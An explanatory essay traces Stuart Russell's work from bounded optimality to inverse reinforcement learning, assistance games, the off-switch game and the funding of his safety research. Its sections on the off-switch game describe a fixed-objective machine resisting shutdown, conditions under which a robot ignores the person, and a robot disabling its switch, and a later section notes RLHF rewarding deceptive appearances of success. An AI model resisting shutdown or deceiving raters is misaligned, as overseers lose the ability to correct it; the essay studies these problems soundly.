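Russell restated the case for bounded optimality in a 1997 essay, *Rationality and Intelligence*. When he revised it almost twenty years later, he still credited the PYI award and the two other NSF grants that supported his work with Subramanian. All three had probably ended long before the revision, so he was most likely crediting them for supporting the research behind the original essay. Other papers from the period may credit the award too.

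Neither the work on bounded optimality nor the work on hidden variables includes the applications to robots promised in the abstract. Russell and Subramanian only simulated their mail-sorting machine, and the learning experiments used artificial data about insurance, car faults and DNA.

The closest work from Russell's group concerned road vehicles. *Stochastic simulation algorithms for dynamic probabilistic networks* (Kanazawa, Koller and Russell, 1995) describes a way to track a changing scene from imperfect sensor readings. The program simulates many possible versions of events. In the standard method, these diverge from reality over time, and in one test with 25 versions, all had become impossible after 39 steps. The new method repeatedly copies the versions that best match the latest readings and drops the others. Combined with a second technique that uses each new reading to guide the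 next guess, it kept the error low for all 50 steps of the test.

Kanazawa and colleagues reported using networks of this type to monitor motorway traffic and to control an autonomous vehicle. A self-driving car is a robot in the broad sense, so controlling one is close to what the abstract describes. But the main text of their paper has no funding note, so it doesn't connect the vehicle work to the award.

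## From a given objective to an uncertain one

The designers of the 1995 mail sorter wanted it to put letters in the right bins, reject as few as possible and avoid jams, and they decided how much each goal mattered. Russell and Subramanian described the utility function as "external to the agent and its environment" and wrote that it defines the problem the designer has to solve. Their theorems concern how well a limited machine can do once somebody has supplied that function.

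Russell's safety research starts from the premise that probably nobody can specify the objective correctly. Suppose the sorter's designers forget that a clerk has to deal with every rejected letter by hand, and so assign no penalty to rejection. The best program will then reject letters far too readily. Bounded optimality does not prevent this, because the bounded optimal program is the best one for whatever utility function the designers wrote down.

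In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) uses "standard model" to mean building machines that optimise a fixed, known objective, and he calls this practice a mistake. In the 1980s, he writes, AI researchers accepted that machines would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of their actions, "but we continued to assume perfect knowledge of the objective". That is a fair description of his own work under the award. His learning research dealt with uncertain facts, such as which disease a patient has, and his work on bounded optimality dealt with limited computation.

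The break is narrower than it first looks, though, because both programmes place the utility function outside the machine. The later work replaces the 1995 designer, who could write the function down, with people who cannot, so the machine has to treat the function as another unknown and look for evidence about it.

### Learning objectives from behaviour

In the *Defining Intelligence* interview, Russell said that by 1994, while the PYI award was still running, he could see that building systems smarter than their makers raised a problem of control. He compared it to a gorilla asking whether its ancestors should have produced humans. But he did not yet understand exactly why people would lose control. He said he had not thought much about the subject early on and had been "a pretty straightforward techno-optimist" in his youth.

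Four years later, Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in a three-page conference paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine learns how to behave from the rewards it receives, whereas in the inverse problem it observes behaviour and works out which rewards would explain it. Russell later used the idea for safety, but he first proposed it for other reasons. According to an explanatory page on LessWrong, an online forum, these included reconstructing the rewards that drive humans and animals, which nobody can observe directly, and helping machines to learn tasks from demonstrations.

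Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions that would make a given pattern of behaviour optimal, and derived three algorithms for finding such a function. The set always has more than one member. A driver who brakes at every amber light may fear accidents, fines, or both, and a reward of zero for everything would make any driving optimal. The method also assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal, which is a strong assumption about people.

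Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to safety in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They modeled the person and the robot as players in a single game, now called an assistance game. Both receive the person's reward, but at the start only the person knows what it is. They proved that both players can do worse if the person acts as she would alone. For example, someone who can lay a table in five minutes might spend ten showing a household robot where everything goes, and save time overall if the robot then does the job every evening. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed how to turn the search for the best pair of strategies into a standard planning problem with hidden information.

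*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea not only to Russell's group but also to Alan Fern and colleagues, who in 2014 described an assistant that helps a user whose goal it cannot observe.

Russell took the argument to general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Introducing him on Aventine's podcast, the host Kurt Andersen summarised Russell's view that superintelligent machines will serve people only if designers build a fundamental uncertainty into them.

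### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop a person from switching it off, even without any instinct for survival, since, as Russell has put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a very small assistance game to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off. A robot in the game has a possible action. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or press the off switch.

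Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which, but the robot doesn't.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a fully rational person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The robot therefore does best by waiting. Its aim is to maximise the person's utility, so it loses nothing when she stops an action that would have harmed her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

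The robot has a reason to wait because it can learn about the person's preferences from her decision. Uncertainty alone would not make it wait, because a robot that could learn nothing more about the action would treat it exactly like one known to be worth 2 and go ahead. The robot would also have no reason to preserve a switch that worked at random, since waiting would be worth only 1 if a coin toss decided whether the action went ahead.

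Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a rational agent's expected outcome worse. The value of a computation in Russell and Wefald's metareasoning has the same form. It is the outcome the agent expects with the extra information, here 6, minus the outcome it expects without it, here 2. The main difference is that the off-switch game has no penalty for time. If the penalty for waiting were more than 4 units, this robot would act without waiting. Both results draw on general decision theory, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that the earlier work led to the later.

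### When the person makes mistakes

People are not fully rational. Suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. A good action now goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

If the person errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 5. At *e* = 0.4 it is worth 2, the same as acting, and above that the robot does better to ignore the person. Sometimes it should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not be able to switch the car off.

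They also analysed a person whose mistakes depend on the stakes. Under their formula, someone who errs 12% of the time when 10 units are at stake errs 45% of the time when only 1 unit is. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(*C*)

Here π′ measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its true value, and P(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. The other term, the benefit of her knowledge, grows with the robot's uncertainty.

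The main objection to the approach follows from this formula. As the robot learns, its uncertainty shrinks, and so does its reason to defer. The simpler example shows how quickly this happens.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a fully rational person | Highest error rate at which waiting is no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
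| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In this example, waiting is better only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is certain does harm by acting alone only if it is mistaken. A wrong model of the person can do similar harm. If the robot believes she decides by tossing a coin, it will act, with an expected value of 2. If she in fact errs only one time in twenty, letting her decide would have had an expected value of 5.5.

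Hadfield-Menell and colleagues largely accept the objection. They warn that an overconfident machine "will be difficult to correct", and say designers must represent a machine's uncertainty accurately. A machine made as uncertain as possible could not tell which actions are worth proposing. In their calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They add that even a machine that knew a person's preferences exactly might still need an off switch, because it might lack some fact about the world that the person has.

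They left for future work the case where the robot's model of the person is wrong, and suggested that researchers look for robot strategies that are safe across a range of human behaviour. They also acknowledged that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

This reply gives designers a goal but no way to check whether they have met it. People want an off switch largely for cases where the designers have made a mistake, and the proof gives no protection if the mistake is in the robot's own probabilities.

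### Where bounded rationality returns

A machine that learns from people has to take their mistakes into account. In *If We Succeed*, Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. An observer who assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the player wanted to lose. Russell traces such mistakes partly to people's limited computing power, and argues that machines must take account of how human thinking works. The same limits make people organise their lives in layers. Someone writing an essay decides to draft the introduction and then chooses the words, without comparing every possible sequence of them. A machine that has not identified which of these tasks a person is doing will probably misinterpret her behaviour.

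Bounded optimality offers one way to model such a person, but the machine must then infer hidden limits from behaviour, which is also difficult for psychologists. A losing move is equally consistent with a player who wants to win but cannot see far ahead and a brilliant player who wants to lose. To choose the sensible explanation, the machine needs prior assumptions about people, which are a form of inductive bias.

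The clearest documented link between the two programmes is a grant proposal. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, recommended $342,727 for a project led by Russell, *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*. According to the abstract, the research would centre on a game-theoretic version of inverse reinforcement learning, and "rational metareasoning and bounded optimality will inform" the study of human and machine computational limits. In the abstract's example of a human limit, humanity's failure to cure cancer does not mean that people don't care about it. The machine has to balance working out the right action against the need to act quickly, a problem Russell had worked on since the 1980s. The proposal is evidence only of what he intended, however. The off-switch paper, for example, uses a simple formula for human error and no theory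 of bounded optimality.

In describing his own career, Russell puts less weight on the connection. In the Edge interview, he named bounded optimality and metareasoning as the contributions from that period he was most proud of. When he discussed the risks of AI, he did not relate them to either idea, but cited the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Russell said he found Wiener's paper inspiring.

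### Who paid for the safety research

The FLI money came from a programme that Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, calls the first of its kind. Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a US grant-making organisation, provided about $7 million for 37 research teams. Krakovna's slides *AI Risk Why and How* date the awards to July 2015 and list Russell's project among them.

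In August 2016, Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Russell. That is about 21 times the recorded total of his PYI award, without adjusting for inflation. The proposed topics included human inconsistency and the implications of computational limitations. At the time, Russell also had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. He had applied to NSF for another $7 million to $10 million, but Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the decision. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2021 with a five-year grant that Good Ventures, a foundation that works with it, lists at $11,955,246.

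NSF helped fund the later work through new grants. "The Off-Switch Game" lists an NSF CAREER award, from the programme that eventually replaced Russell's, and an NSF graduate fellowship for Dylan Hadfield-Menell. It also lists support from the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and two Berkeley centres. The PYI award had ended almost twenty years earlier.

### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

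For years, researchers could solve only toy assistance games. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, a group that includes Russell, earlier games took place on small grids, with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones and about ten or fewer possible settings of the person's reward. Their own game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for any assistant to consider one by one.

Their algorithm performs well in experiments but has no guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provided the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for games that repeat over many rounds. Its coauthors include Russell and Michael Jordan, another former PYI winner. In each round of these games, the person sees what she currently wants and acts. The assistant sees only her action, responds, and then learns how much reward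 they both received.

The first obstacle is the number of possible strategies. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are already about 30 billion pairs of strategies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues addressed this by treating the assistant's strategy as a set of paired actions, with one response to each human action. Each added pair helps less as the set grows, and good approximate methods exist for problems with that property. The players must also learn to coordinate without a common language, which they do by having the person change her strategy rarely while the assistant adapts quickly.

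Over time, the two players' average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share if a conjecture that most complexity theorists accept is true. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts the remaining shortfall to about a third, or to a tenth if the players agree on a code beforehand.

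Assistance games are also relevant to how companies train chatbots. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) treats reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, as one way to solve an assistance game. It also cites research on how this training can lead to deception. A rater who sees only part of what a system did may reward it for appearing to do well.

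The 2026 guarantee does not remove that risk, because it assumes that the assistant observes the true reward after every round. It also requires the person to follow her own learning algorithm, recalculating a joint strategy for both players as her preferences change. Few people could do that, and how an assistant can learn from someone with ordinary human limits remains an open problem.
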